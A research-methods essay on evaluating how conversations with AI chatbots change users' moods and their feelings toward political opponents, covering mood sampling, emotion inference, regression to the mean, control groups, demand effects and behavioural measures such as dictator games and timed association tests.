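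The table shows an invented week for a man who uses a companion chatbot on five evenings. He rates his mood on a valence slider from 0 to 100 just before and after each chat, and answers five random prompts a day.

| Day | Before chat | After chat | Average of random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 42 | 54 | 56 |
| Tuesday | 38 | 52 | 54 |
| Wednesday | – | – | 59 |
| Thursday | 45 | 55 | 57 |
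| Friday | 40 | 51 | 55 |
| Saturday | – | – | 58 |
| Sunday | 35 | 53 | 53 |
| **Average** | **40** | **53** | **56** |

His mood rises after each of the five chats, by 13 points on average. But if the random prompts also averaged 56 in the week before he installed the app, his week as a whole was no better than before. The lift may fade within an hour, or the chats may have replaced phone calls to a friend that cheered him up just as much. The week might also have been worse without the chatbot, but only a comparison with similar people who did not use it could show that.

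Researchers have to analyze the ratings from random prompts separately from the chat ratings. Averaging all 45 of his ratings together would give about 54 instead of 56. The chatbot would seem to have made his week slightly worse, but the average would be lower only because the extra ratings came from his lowest moments.

### Emotion inferred from text

Asking people how they feel interrupts them, so some researchers infer emotion from what users write. The Facebook emotional contagion experiment, for example, counted emotional words in people's posts. Newer studies use language models. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests this method more directly than most. For 14 days, 19 people described events in their lives to an AI companion and rated their own feelings from 1 to 9 before seeing the AI's estimates.

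The model's estimates correlated at 0.67 with people's own ratings of valence (how good or bad they felt), but at only 0.24 with their ratings of arousal (how calm or agitated they were). A simpler method based on a dictionary of emotional words reached 0.32 for valence and 0.02 for arousal. One participant said, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad." Another began softening her wording because the AI kept exaggerating her feelings, so the measurement changed the text it was based on.

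The errors could even reverse a finding. The model also estimated how people would feel after each conversation, and its estimates of arousal were 1.1 points too low on average. Before the conversation, they had been only 0.1 too low. People's own ratings of arousal rose by about 0.3, so:

change according to the model ≈ 0.3 − (1.1 − 0.1) = −0.7

A researcher who relied on the model would have concluded that the conversations calmed people down, when people reported feeling slightly more activated.

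Ye and colleagues found a different mismatch. Their 45 students used a specialised mindfulness chatbot, a general-purpose one or a website for 30 days. Software estimated the probability that each message to a chatbot was negative, neutral or positive, and turned these into a score from 0 to 10:

score = 0 × P(negative) + 5 × P(neutral) + 10 × P(positive)

A message with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 would score 7.5. Scores rose by 4.28 points with the specialised chatbot and by 1.59 with the general one, a large difference (d = 0.99). But when students reported their mood by choosing one of five emojis, the study detected no difference between the groups. The specialised chatbot may have taught people to write more positively without making them feel better. The study could also have missed a real difference in mood, because each group had only about 15 students. Ye and colleagues treat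 the text score as a measure of language, not of emotional state.

Using human readers instead of software would not solve the problem. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotions that writers reported with labels from other people and from language models. Both the people and the models were often wrong, and the people did worse on almost every test. High agreement between a model and human readers may therefore only mean that they make similar mistakes.

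### Voices, faces and skin

Voice recordings carry information that transcripts lose, but a model trained on them can still learn how excited people sound without learning how excited they feel. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on recordings that listeners had labelled for emotion, then tested them on other recordings. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. In a set of unscripted monologues, a voice model's estimates of arousal, or how excited the speaker was, agreed with listeners' labels at 0.48 but with the speakers' own ratings at only 0.03.

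Valence was easier, with agreement of roughly 0.3 between most models and the speakers. For some models, agreement rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when speakers talked about things that mattered a great deal to them. This is encouraging for studies of personal conversations, although one of the tested language models was also used to judge which topics mattered. Models also did better on recordings of actors who rated themselves after watching the footage, so evaluators should be wary of accuracy figures from acted emotions.

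Sensors record the body more directly. A study described in PsyPost's *negative emotions are linked to higher trust in political statements* measured people's heart rate and the sweat on their fingers while they read political claims, and used software to estimate seven emotions from their faces. Sweating indicates arousal but not valence, because people sweat from delight as well as dread. Facial software detects muscle movements, which may not match what people feel, since they can smile out of politeness or keep a straight face while furious. Betella and Verschure note that physiological readings are prone to errors, especially outside the laboratory, so researchers usually collect people's own ratings as well.

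Text, voice and sensor data measure how emotion shows, and people do not always show what they feel. Self-reports have faults too, since people can misjudge their feelings and demand effects can distort their answers. But to measure whether a chatbot made someone feel better, researchers should use that person's own rating as the main outcome. The other data can add detail about when a change happened, once researchers have checked them against self-reports from the same kind of conversation.

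### Regression to the mean

People often open a companion chatbot because they feel bad. Unusually low moods tend to rise by themselves, just as unusually high ones tend to fall, so many users would feel better half an hour later whatever they did. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The man in the invented week shows how large it can be. His usual mood is 56, and he opens the app at an average of 40. Suppose that his ratings half an hour apart correlate at 0.5 and are equally spread out. His expected mood half an hour later, without any chat, is:

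56 + 0.5 × (40 − 56) = 48

He would have gained 8 points anyway, so the chatbot could account for at most 5 of the 13 points. The higher the correlation, the smaller the natural recovery would be.

The results from Quan and colleagues' AI companion follow the same pattern. People who started with a valence of 4 or below gained 1.34 points on average, while those who started at 7 or above lost 0.11. Arousal fell when people began a conversation anxious and rose when they began dejected. Quan and colleagues say these changes are consistent with the AI helping people regulate their emotions. Regression to the mean would also produce larger gains from low starting points and move high and low arousal in opposite directions. It may not explain the whole effect, since valence rose by 0.53 points across all sessions. But without a control group, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from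 the AI.

Evaluators can separate an AI's effect on mood from natural recovery by randomly assigning what people do after they report a feeling. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes experiments in which participants wrote about an emotional experience and were then randomly assigned to discuss it with an AI or with another person. Both groups should recover naturally to the same extent, so a difference between them would reflect the listener. To find out whether talking to the AI is better than waiting, an evaluator would need a third group that waits or does something neutral for the same length of time.

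### Repeated questions and spreading moods

Being asked about loneliness six times a day could make someone notice it more, or annoy them so much that they tap the same answer every time. Giving the control group the same questions on the same schedule makes these effects similar in both groups. Evaluators can also question a random subset of participants less often and check whether their final wellbeing scores differ from everyone else's.

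Missing answers are a bigger problem when one group skips more prompts than another. In the trial by Ye and colleagues, students met their practice target in 71% of weeks with the specialised chatbot but only 42% with the general one. If mood were rated only during sessions, the ratings would come from different kinds of days in each group, perhaps with more bad days for the students who practised more often. Prompting students at random times, whether or not they are using the chatbot, helps to avoid this.

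Mood can also affect answers to unrelated questions. A chatbot that puts the minimum-wage voter in a good mood may lead her to rate Republicans, her job and the weather more favorably. To check for this, an evaluator can add a feeling thermometer for a group that the chatbot never mentions, such as dentists. If her ratings of Republicans and dentists both rise 6 degrees more than the control group's, the chatbot has probably improved her mood rather than her view of Republicans. Asking about Republicans before mood also helps, because a question about mood may lead her to draw on it in later answers.

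Correcting for mood statistically by comparing only people who felt equally good after the chat can introduce a new bias, because people were randomly assigned to a chatbot but not to a mood. Someone who feels good after a hostile conversation about Republicans may differ in many ways from someone who feels equally good after a chat about cooking.

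## Designing a conversation experiment that separates feelings from beliefs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot can change how warmly the minimum-wage voter feels toward Republicans without changing her view of the minimum wage. Besides writing good survey questions, the evaluator has to choose what to compare the conversation with, vary the party the chatbot speaks for independently of its arguments, ask the same people about the policy and about Republicans, and check that the chatbot followed its instructions.

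### Choosing the comparison

The simplest design measures the same people before and after the conversation. In a study by Lira Luttges and colleagues, 500 partisans spent ten minutes asking GPT-4o, which played a typical member of the other party, about environmental policy. Their average warmth toward that party rose by 4.3 points, from 29.3 to 33.7. Their warmth toward their own party fell by one or two points, so the conversation had not just made them rate everyone higher. But the rise could still have come from something other than the conversation, such as thinking about the other party for ten minutes or guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

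In another experiment, the same team added two control groups. They randomly assigned 679 Democrats to one of three ten-minute activities, then asked them to rate Republicans.

| Activity | Average warmth toward Republicans |
|---|---|
| Chat with a "Republican" chatbot about environmental policy | 29.2 |
| Chat with a chatbot that debated whether cats or dogs are better | 17.0 |
| Playing the video game *Space Invaders* | 17.1 |

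The Republican chatbot had an effect of d = 0.58 compared with the pet chat and 0.59 compared with the game. The game group rules out absorbing activity in general as the explanation for the higher ratings, and the pet chat group rules out AI conversation in general. The two control groups gave almost identical ratings, so chatting with an AI seems to have made no difference in itself.

The Republican chatbot still differed from the pet chatbot in several ways at once. It spoke for a party, discussed politics and gave information about what Republicans think. The participants who talked with it also pretended to be non-partisan policy researchers, a role that may encourage open-minded listening, while nobody in the control groups played a role. Other controls could separate these explanations:

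| Control | What a remaining difference would show |
|---|---|
| A Republican chatbot that talks about pets | The political content matters, not just pleasant contact with the other side |
| A chatbot with no party that discusses environmental policy | The party label matters, or what the chatbot reveals about Republicans |
| A short text about what Republicans think | Conversation adds something to the information |
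| The same chat without the researcher role | The role matters |

The Republican chatbot that talks about pets would be especially useful because friendly contact may be enough to reduce polarization. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite an experiment by Santoro and Broockman in which pairs of people from opposing parties became less polarized after describing their perfect day to each other, but not after debating their disagreements.

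The three-arm experiment also had no baseline warmth rating, so there is no direct check on whether the groups began alike. The researchers recruited 753 people and excluded those who failed a bot check, kept switching browser tabs or took far too long. This left 198 people in the Republican-chatbot group, 244 in the pet group and 237 in the game group. If the groups began at about 251 each, the exclusions removed around a fifth of the first group and no more than 6% of the others. The remaining groups were similar in age and in their shares of women and white people. The Republican-chatbot group was slightly more partisan, which would tend to lower its ratings. The exclusions are therefore unlikely to explain a 12-point difference.

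The effect was larger with control groups than without them, which is odd because controls usually remove false gains. One reason may be that the three-arm experiment included only Democrats, who had gained 5.1 points in the earlier study compared with 3.5 for Republicans. The researcher role may also have helped. People who have already rated Republicans at 20 may also feel some pressure to give a similar answer ten minutes later. That pressure can't be the whole explanation, because a later experiment by the same team had both a baseline and the pet chat, and found an immediate effect of 9.75 points. Evaluators should use both a baseline and a control chat, as that experiment did.

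### Giving the chatbot a party and an argument separately

In human conversations, a person's party often reveals their opinions, so it is hard to tell whether others are reacting to the party or to the opinions. Researchers can separate the two by having a chatbot speak for either party and take either side of an issue. Combining two parties with two positions gives four versions of the chatbot, in what is called a 2×2 factorial design.

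Kim and colleagues used this design in September 2025 with 1,983 American adults who identified with or leaned toward one of the two main parties. It had six steps:

1. Participants rated their warmth toward Democrats and Republicans.
2. They chose the political issue that mattered most to them and wrote a few sentences about their position. The economy was the most popular choice.
3. GPT-4.1 condensed this into one sentence beginning "I believe", which participants could correct. They rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 and guessed how Democrats and Republicans would rate it.
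4. Chance assigned each person a chatbot that represented their own party or the other one, and that agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers balanced the four groups by party and by trust in AI.
5. The chatbot announced its role in its first message, for example "From the viewpoint of many Republicans, I agree with you." The conversation lasted up to four exchanges.
6. Participants answered the questions about warmth and the issue again.

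Participants wrote their own statements, so the researchers knew exactly what agreeing or disagreeing with each one meant. But people usually agree with a summary of their own opinion. Most participants probably started near the top of the agreement scale, which would leave little room for an increase.

### Measuring both outcomes in the same people

Kim and colleagues asked every participant about both the issue and the parties. If they had asked half the participants about the issue and the other half about the parties, they could still have estimated both average effects, but they couldn't have tested whether the people who felt warmer toward a party were the ones who changed their minds about the issue.

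The table compares three of the chatbots with the fourth, which represented the participant's own party and agreed. An asterisk marks a difference that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Outcome | Own party, disagreed | Other party, agreed | Other party, disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward own party | −2.28\* | −1.03\* | −0.74 |
| Warmth toward other party | +0.86 | +4.27\* | +2.28\* |
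| Gap between the two | −3.12\* | −5.29\* | −3.02\* |

The agreeing chatbot from the other party had the largest effect on the gap, which had averaged 47.5 points before the conversations. The fall follows from the changes in the two ratings:

−1.03 − 4.27 = −5.30

The published figure is −5.29 because the researchers estimated each outcome separately, with slightly different statistical adjustments. About four fifths of this fall came from warmer feelings toward the other party. Among participants who talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party, nearly three quarters of the fall came from colder feelings toward that party.

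The effect of the party label also depended on whether the chatbot agreed with the participant. Switching the label from the participant's own party to the other party raised warmth toward the other party by 4.27 points when the chatbot agreed, but by only 1.42 points (2.28 − 0.86) when it disagreed. An experiment with only disagreeing chatbots would have made contact with the other side look much less effective.

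Participants' positions on their chosen issue did not detectably change in any condition. Kim and colleagues conclude that polarization can be reduced without persuasion. Their result supports this, but the agreeing chatbot is a weak test of whether feelings can change while beliefs stay the same, because it endorsed what participants already thought and gave them no reason to change their minds.

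The disagreeing chatbot from the participant's own party is a better test, but its results are less clear. In an analysis that left out the pilot participants, it moved people about 1.3 points toward the middle of the agreement scale (95% interval −3.0 to +0.4, where negative values mean movement toward the middle). That is much smaller than the 8.62-point shift Hackenburg and colleagues found with one GPT-4o model, but the interval includes shifts about as large as the 2.28-point fall in warmth toward the participant's own party. Among people who discussed something other than the economy, positions became 2.8 points more moderate and warmth toward their own party fell by 2.9 points. The topic comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that feelings and beliefs sometimes moved together.

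Participants' satisfaction with the agreeing chatbot was 0.28 points lower on a five-point scale when it was from the other party than when it was from their own, even though the other-party chatbot left them warmer toward their opponents. Asking whether people enjoyed a conversation is therefore a poor substitute for asking how they feel about a group.

### The opposite pattern

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found changed positions without a matching change in how people regarded their opponents. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their social and political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's initial view in one of four ways:

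- a general message
- a message tailored to the person's background and opinions
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions that encouraged people to persuade themselves

One control group read a message about board games and the other chatted about them. The researchers combined the two groups because their results did not differ.

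Seven of the eight combinations of topic and method moved people's positions toward the model's argument, typically by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The exception was the motivational interview on immigration. Tailored messages and conversations were not clearly more persuasive than the general message.

Argyle and colleagues also asked four questions about "democratic reciprocity", or seeing people who disagree as reasonable and worthy of respect. On immigration, people who had moved closer to their opponents did not detectably respect them more, as they should have if disagreement were the main cause of hostility. Reciprocity rose only after the two kinds of conversation about schools. Argyle and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model's messages often included arguments for tolerating different views, and so for respecting opponents.

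Together, the two papers make it hard to argue that feelings must always follow beliefs, or the reverse. They don't establish that each can change without the other, because their measures differ. Kim and colleagues asked about warmth toward parties, while Argyle and colleagues asked about respect for people on the other side of an issue, and someone can respect opponents without feeling warm toward them. GPT-4's messages also carried no party labels, so participants had less reason to think about Republicans or Democrats.

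Argyle and colleagues asked about the issue before and after the messages but about reciprocity only afterwards, which made a small change in reciprocity harder to detect. More generally, a significant effect on one outcome and a non-significant effect on another do not show that the two effects differ. Researchers have to convert both outcomes to standard deviations and test the difference directly.

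An earlier study by the same team is a closer match. It used AI to improve the tone of online political conversations, which increased reciprocity without changing people's positions. The immigration result was the reverse on the same kind of measure, but the two studies used AI for different tasks, so the contrast could come from the design.

A single experiment could test this properly by varying two parts of the chatbot's message independently. The chatbot would either argue against the voter's view of the minimum wage or explain the policy neutrally. It would also either describe what ordinary Republicans care about or not mention them. If the argument changed only her view of the policy, and the description changed only her warmth toward Republicans, that would be strong evidence that an AI system can affect each separately.

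### Beliefs about the other party

Even that experiment would not show that feelings had changed without any change in belief, because a description of Republicans can change what the voter thinks they are like. Similarly, in the study by Kim and colleagues, the agreeing chatbot from the other party left people's opinion of the policy unchanged but made them see that party's position as 11.3 points closer to their own, more than twice the chatbot's effect on warmth.

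The new belief was not necessarily true, because the chatbot told participants that many members of the other party agreed with them, whatever they had written. Someone with a very unusual opinion could have come away feeling warmer toward the other party but misinformed about how many of its members agreed. An evaluator should compare participants' guesses about that agreement with real survey results to check whether they became less accurate.

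Lira Luttges and colleagues made this comparison in their before-and-after study. On a scale from 1 to 5, Republicans rated their own concern about buying environmentally friendly products at 3.73 on average, but Democrats guessed 2.16. The Republican chatbot's own answers averaged 3.08, which was too low but far closer to the truth than most Democrats' guesses, so listening to it could make Democrats more accurate.

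Democrats whose guesses improved more also tended to warm more (a correlation of 0.22). Among Republicans, whose guesses about Democrats were already fairly accurate, the correlation was −0.01, yet they still warmed by 3.5 points. Corrected beliefs about environmental attitudes therefore can't easily explain the Republicans' change. They may have corrected some other belief, for example about how reasonable Democrats are, or found the conversation more pleasant than they expected.

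The three-arm experiment does not resolve this because it did not measure beliefs about Republicans. Neither study measured participants' own environmental views again afterwards, so it is unclear whether people who became warmer also changed their minds about policy. To test the role of corrected beliefs, researchers could randomly assign some people to read the true average of 3.73 without talking to a chatbot. If this warmed Democrats as much as the conversation did, correcting the mistake would be enough to explain the effect. If it corrected their guesses but left their warmth unchanged, the conversation must have done something more.

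### Checking what the chatbot did

A chatbot may ignore its instructions, or follow them in a way that participants don't notice. Kim and colleagues checked for both. Before the experiment, a researcher read 100 replies to simulated participants and judged that 97 clearly kept to the assigned party and position. After the conversations, the researchers asked the real participants whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them.

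| Chatbot | Participants who recognised its position |
|---|---|
| Own party, agreed | 96.5% |
| Own party, disagreed | 53.6% |
| Other party, agreed | 81.5% |
| Other party, disagreed | 62.8% |

Nearly half of the people whose own party's chatbot disagreed with them did not notice the disagreement. Kim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's respectful tone made it less obvious. Most effects were larger among people who recognised the chatbot's position, so they think their main results understate the effects. They may be right, but leaving people out after the conversation weakens the random assignment, as it did in the study by Jeboda and colleagues. Kim and colleagues sensibly kept everyone in their main analysis.

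Evaluators should also check the chatbots' instructions for differences that nobody meant to test. All four chatbots had to remain respectful, but the disagreeing ones also had to correct the common belief that party members all think alike and that the other side is extreme. These extra instructions were supposed to stop the model from being too accommodating, but they could also explain why even a disagreeing chatbot from the other party increased warmth toward that party. Among people who recognised the chatbot's position, the increase shrank from 2.28 points to 0.72 and was no longer statistically significant.

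The chatbots in these experiments were instructed to be civil. This made them unusually considerate partisans, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that copies the tone of political arguments online. In tests before the study, an automated toxicity detector gave the chatbot's replies a maximum score of 0.27 out of 1, even when simulated participants were abusive. In later experiments, Lira Luttges and colleagues also asked the chatbot to be warm, to joke, and to admit where its own side was wrong.

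Politeness is a less likely explanation for the three-arm result. The Republican chatbot in that experiment had a simpler instruction to answer honestly and talk like a normal person. A language model that scored the transcripts rated the pet chatbot slightly more empathetic than the Republican one and about equally friendly. The Republican chatbot stood out for contradicting stereotypes about Republicans. Although the scores are automated, they are a useful check because they describe the conversations participants had.

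A good routine would be to test the instructions on simulated participants, then have people who don't know the assigned conditions label a sample of the real transcripts. They should record the chatbot's party, position, and tone, and anything it says about members of either group.

### Baselines that make an effect look larger

The 5.29-point fall reported by Kim and colleagues is a difference between two conversations. They chose the agreeing chatbot from participants' own party as the comparison because most political discussion takes place between people who already agree. This comparison is suitable for estimating the effect of replacing such a conversation with a different one, but it doesn't show how either conversation compares with having none.

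The distinction matters because people in the comparison group became more polarized. According to a second statistical model, the gap between their party ratings grew by 1.76 points during the study. The same model put the effect of the agreeing chatbot from the other party at −4.75, so the change within that group was:

1.76 − 4.75 = −2.99

More than a third of the estimated effect therefore came from the comparison group moving the other way. For each of the two disagreeing chatbots, the group itself changed by only about −0.9 or −1.0. A reader who took the published differences as changes from people's starting points would overestimate all three changes.

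These within-group changes also share the weaknesses of any before-and-after study. A fifth group that chatted about something unrelated to politics would have shown whether polarization rose because of the agreeing chatbot from people's own party or because people answered the same questions twice. Whatever control they use, researchers should report the average before and after in every group so that readers can see which group changed.

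### Demand effects

Someone who talks with a friendly Republican chatbot and then rates Republicans can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. People in the other two arms of the experiment, who debated pets or played a game, had no comparable clue, so part of the 12-point difference could be politeness toward the researchers.

Kim and colleagues argue that their design is less vulnerable to demand effects because everyone did the same task, a political conversation with a partisan chatbot. They reason that participants could have distorted the comparison only by guessing which version was supposed to reduce polarization. They also cite an experiment by Mummolo and Peterson, who found that telling participants the purpose of a study barely changed its results, and that even paying them to give the expected answers did not reliably produce those answers. This is reassuring, but a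 participant who hears "From the viewpoint of many Republicans, I agree with you" could suspect that she is supposed to like Republicans more, even without knowing about the other versions. Kim and colleagues accept that they cannot rule demand effects out.

An evaluator can estimate how much such guesses matter by randomly assigning participants, before the final questions, to read that the researchers expect people to feel warmer, that they expect people to feel colder, or nothing at all. If the first two groups differ by only one point, these guesses are unlikely to explain a 12-point effect. Asking participants at the end what they thought the study was about is easier but less informative, since some will work out the purpose only when asked. Mixing the party ratings with ratings of other groups makes the purpose less obvious. Behaviour that requires participants to give something up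 is harder to fake than a rating.

### The ethics of raising hostility

All these experiments tested conversations that might make people less hostile or more moderate. The chatbot in the opening example did the opposite when it said that Republicans don't care about poor people. Researchers have good reason to be wary of testing such a chatbot on real voters, because some would leave the study disliking Republicans more than when they arrived. Participants can consent to that risk, but the Republicans they meet afterwards have not. Telling participants at the end that the chatbot was following instructions may not remove that dislike.

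Little is known about how easily an AI system can raise hostility. In Kim and colleagues' comparison group, people who talked with an agreeing chatbot from their own party became slightly more polarized, which is one hint. Jeboda and colleagues detected no effect from separate-identity conversations, but those conversations may not have been very divisive. In the before-and-after study by Lira Luttges and colleagues, only 1.5% of the chatbot's messages reinforced a stereotype about the other party, too few to show the effect of doing so frequently.

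Researchers also can't assume that a chatbot able to warm people's feelings by 4 points could cool them by the same amount. Hostile claims may be more memorable than friendly ones, or people may distrust a chatbot that insults their neighbours. Thermometer ratings also have less room to fall than to rise, since participants in Kim and colleagues' study rated the other party at only 26.6 on average before the conversation.

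The ethical limit has exceptions. Some studies, such as Google DeepMind's, already expose people to messages that malign a group. Adding a feeling thermometer to such a study would not expose anyone to anything new, and it would show whether the risk the researchers had already accepted was real.

Evaluators can study increases in hostility in several less harmful ways. They can test what ordinary assistants already do, for example by comparing a chatbot that flatters a user's political views with one that stays neutral. They can use the trivial groups described earlier, since any ill will toward such a group should matter little outside the study. They can also stop the study if average warmth falls below a preset limit.

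Whichever option they choose, they should explain the manipulation afterwards, offer participants the kind of conversation that has increased warmth in other experiments, and measure warmth again before participants leave. They would still need to measure it again some weeks later, because most of the warmth gained from such conversations fades within a week, and the hostility might last longer.

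## Checking self-reports against behaviour

The Republican chatbot in the three-arm experiment raised Democrats' ratings of Republicans by about 12 degrees, but participants gave up nothing by moving a slider. Evaluators can check ratings by offering people a choice that requires them to give up money, time or comfort, although these tests also have weaknesses.

### Reasons to doubt a rating

Participants' guesses about a study's purpose seem to distort results less than researchers once feared. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and found that revealing a study's purpose barely changed its results. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) changed people's beliefs about the researchers' aims in 11 standard tasks to estimate how far such beliefs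 could distort a result. Their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which is just under 3 degrees on a thermometer with a standard deviation of 21 degrees, or about a quarter of the 12-degree effect. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), a review, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) suggests that Mummolo and Peterson got their result because people skim online surveys. Participants can't act on a hypothesis they haven't taken in. Ten minutes with an openly Republican chatbot is much harder to overlook, so the result may not apply to conversation experiments. Baseline questions might also reveal a study's purpose, but according to *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found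 in 2021 that asking the same question before and after made estimates more precise without biasing them.

Partisan cheering, a different problem, means giving an answer to support one's side, whatever one feels. In a 2024 essay for the Hoover Institution, the political scientist Morris Fiorina describes two friends drinking beer together at a baseball game in rival teams' shirts. Each would probably rate the other team's fans at zero. If the minimum-wage voter's zero rating of Republicans is also cheering, a pleasant chat may raise it just by making cheering seem out of place, without changing her feelings.

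Researchers usually detect cheering, where people give answers that favour their party but that they don't believe, by paying for correct answers. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* quotes the researcher Graham as saying that partisan bias in answers about economic statistics shrinks when people are paid. It is unclear whether the unpaid answers are lies or come from biased reasoning. Graham's own experiment, with over 2,800 American adults in spring 2025, suggests that the partisan gap in views of the economy was largely sincere. Payment can't show whether a voter's rating on a feeling thermometer is sincere, because there is no correct answer to compare it with.

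The wish to look good can push ratings in either direction. A participant may rate Republicans warmly to be polite to a friendly chatbot. However, *Social Desirability and Affective Polarization* (2023), based on four surveys, reports that disliking the other party is socially desirable among partisans, and that wanting to look good can affect how much dislike they express, though small changes in the survey's context did not necessarily change answers much. Questions about anger or fear may have the same problem. *How social desirability bias impacts the expression of emotions* (Oceno, 2025) argues that people probably adjust the emotions they report too.

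### Dividing money

In a dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much to give to another. Iyengar and Westwood (2015), in *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines*, gave each player $10 a round and a short profile of the other player that included age, income, race and party. Other participants played a trust game, in which the researchers tripled whatever the player gave and the recipient could send some back. The participants were 814 American partisans. The table shows the average gifts.

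| Game | Giver | To own party | To other party | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Democrats | $3.82 | $3.14 | $0.68 |
| Dictator | Republicans | $3.36 | $2.68 | $0.68 |
| Trust | Democrats | $4.71 | $4.08 | $0.63 |
| Trust | Republicans | $4.45 | $4.21 | $0.24 |

The dictator game measures feeling better than the trust game does, because the player can't get any money back. In the trust game, a player who dislikes Republicans might still give money to one in the hope of a return.

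The difference between the two gifts has the same flaw as the gap between two thermometer ratings, since it does not separate favouritism from hostility. In a second experiment with 1,252 people, Iyengar and Westwood added a recipient whose profile did not mention a party. This gives two scores:

bonus for own party = gift to own party − gift to unlabelled person

penalty for other party = gift to unlabelled person − gift to other party

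The bonus was $0.67 and the penalty $0.63 in the dictator game, compared with $0.30 and $0.63 in the trust game. An evaluator testing a chatbot should also include a person with no party label. If people who talked with the chatbot give 40 cents more to everyone, including Republicans, the chatbot has made them more generous but no fonder of Republicans.

Iyengar and Westwood acknowledge that putting a party in a short profile may make it seem more important than it is in daily life. The amounts also depend on the details of the game. The bonus and penalty in the second dictator game add up to $1.30, nearly twice the difference in the first, although the instructions were the same and the main change was in the profiles. In the first game, 33% of Republicans gave the Democrat nothing, so it could not have shown them becoming more hostile. *Tribalism in America* reports further evidence of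 polarization by party and by ideology from a later test on a national sample, in May 2019, which added a game about paying into a shared pot.

### Choosing people and causes

Iyengar and Westwood also asked 1,021 people to award a scholarship to one of two fictional school leavers. In one version, one candidate had led the Young Democrats and the other the Young Republicans, and the researchers randomly varied their grades. About 80% of partisans chose the candidate from their own party. Even when the Republican had better grades, Democrats chose him only about 30% of the time.

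The score is the percentage of participants who choose their own side, so a weak preference can look strong. If everyone slightly preferred their own party's candidate, the score would be 100%. Participants also gave up nothing by making this choice. *Through the Ideology of the Beholder* cites research finding that partisans are less likely to do business with, work with or date people from the other party. These choices matter more in people's lives, but most people don't make them often enough for a short study to detect a change.

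Donations are easy to score as the share of a bonus that a participant gives away, as in Google DeepMind's experiments. Choosing the recipient is harder. A gift to a campaign for a higher minimum wage mostly reflects the participant's view of the policy. A gift to a disaster relief fund for a strongly Republican county would be a better test of her feelings toward Republicans.

### Timed association tests

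Timed association tests try to measure feelings that people can't easily disguise. Iyengar and Westwood gave a short version to 2,000 adults, who sorted party symbols and words such as "wonderful" and "awful" as fast as they could. In one round, Democratic symbols belonged in the same category as good words. In another, Republican symbols did. People tend to be faster when the pairing matches associations they already have, so the score compares the two rounds:

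D = (average time with Democrats and good paired − average time with Republicans and good paired) / standard deviation of the times

Suppose the voter averages 700 milliseconds when Democrats are paired with "good" and 800 when Republicans are, and her times have a standard deviation of 400. Her score is (700 − 800) / 400 = −0.25, where negative scores indicate a preference for Democrats. In the study, Democrats averaged −0.23 and Republicans averaged 0.27.

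Scores on the timed test correlated at 0.42 with the gap between people's thermometer ratings of the parties, so each measure accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the other. Democrats and Republicans also differed more on the thermometer (d = 1.72) than on the timed test (d = 0.95). Iyengar and Westwood take this as a sign that people become more partisan when they can think about their answers, which would fit with cheering. But random error in the timed scores would also lower that test's d.

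Association tests are criticised mainly for being a poor guide to how people behave, and results on race from the same set of studies illustrate this. White participants favoured white people on the timed test, with an average score of 0.16. But when different white participants chose between a white and a Black scholarship candidate, 56% chose the Black one, and race had no detectable effect on gifts in the money games. Iyengar and Westwood suggest that social norms restrain racial discrimination. Party bias appeared in both the timed test and the choices, but different people took part in each study, so the averages do not show whether those with the most partisan scores discriminated most. An evaluator who finds that a chatbot changes people's timed scores should therefore not report that it will change how they treat others.

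### Three minutes with an opponent

Lira Luttges and colleagues measured how much discomfort people would accept to avoid talking with someone from the other party. They offered 608 partisans a choice between a three-minute text conversation about immigration and a period of writing about their own death. They randomly assigned the conversation partner to be either a real member of the other party or an AI that represented one.

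The period of reflection began at 10 minutes and changed after each choice. If a participant chose the conversation, the reflection was evidently the worse option, so the next offer was shorter. If they chose the reflection, the next offer was longer. (The paper's main text has these two adjustments the wrong way round.) The changes became smaller as the procedure closed in on the point where the participant found both options equally bad. Here is how it might go for the voter:

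| Round | Minutes of reflection offered | Her choice | Change to the next offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Conversation | −5 |
| 2 | 5 | Reflection | +2.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | Conversation | −1.25 |
| 4 | 6.25 | Reflection | +0.625 |
| 5 | 6.875 | Conversation | −0.25 |

In one example, a participant would rather think about death for 6.25 minutes than talk with a Republican for three, but she would choose the conversation over 6.875 minutes of reflection. The procedure lasted at most 12 rounds, and the score was normally the average of the last two offers at which the person switched between the two options. Participants then had to do what they had chosen in the final round. This gave them a reason to choose honestly, although someone who worked out the rule could have chosen the conversation early to shorten the reflection, then switched to it.

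The average was 9.65 minutes for a human partner and 5.06 for an AI, a difference of 4.59 minutes (95% interval 2.44 to 6.74). The medians were much closer, at 3.38 and 3.00, so "twice as averse" describes the averages but not the typical participant. At least half of the people offered a human partner found the conversation little worse than the same amount of time spent thinking about death, and a minority with a very strong aversion produced most of the difference between the averages.

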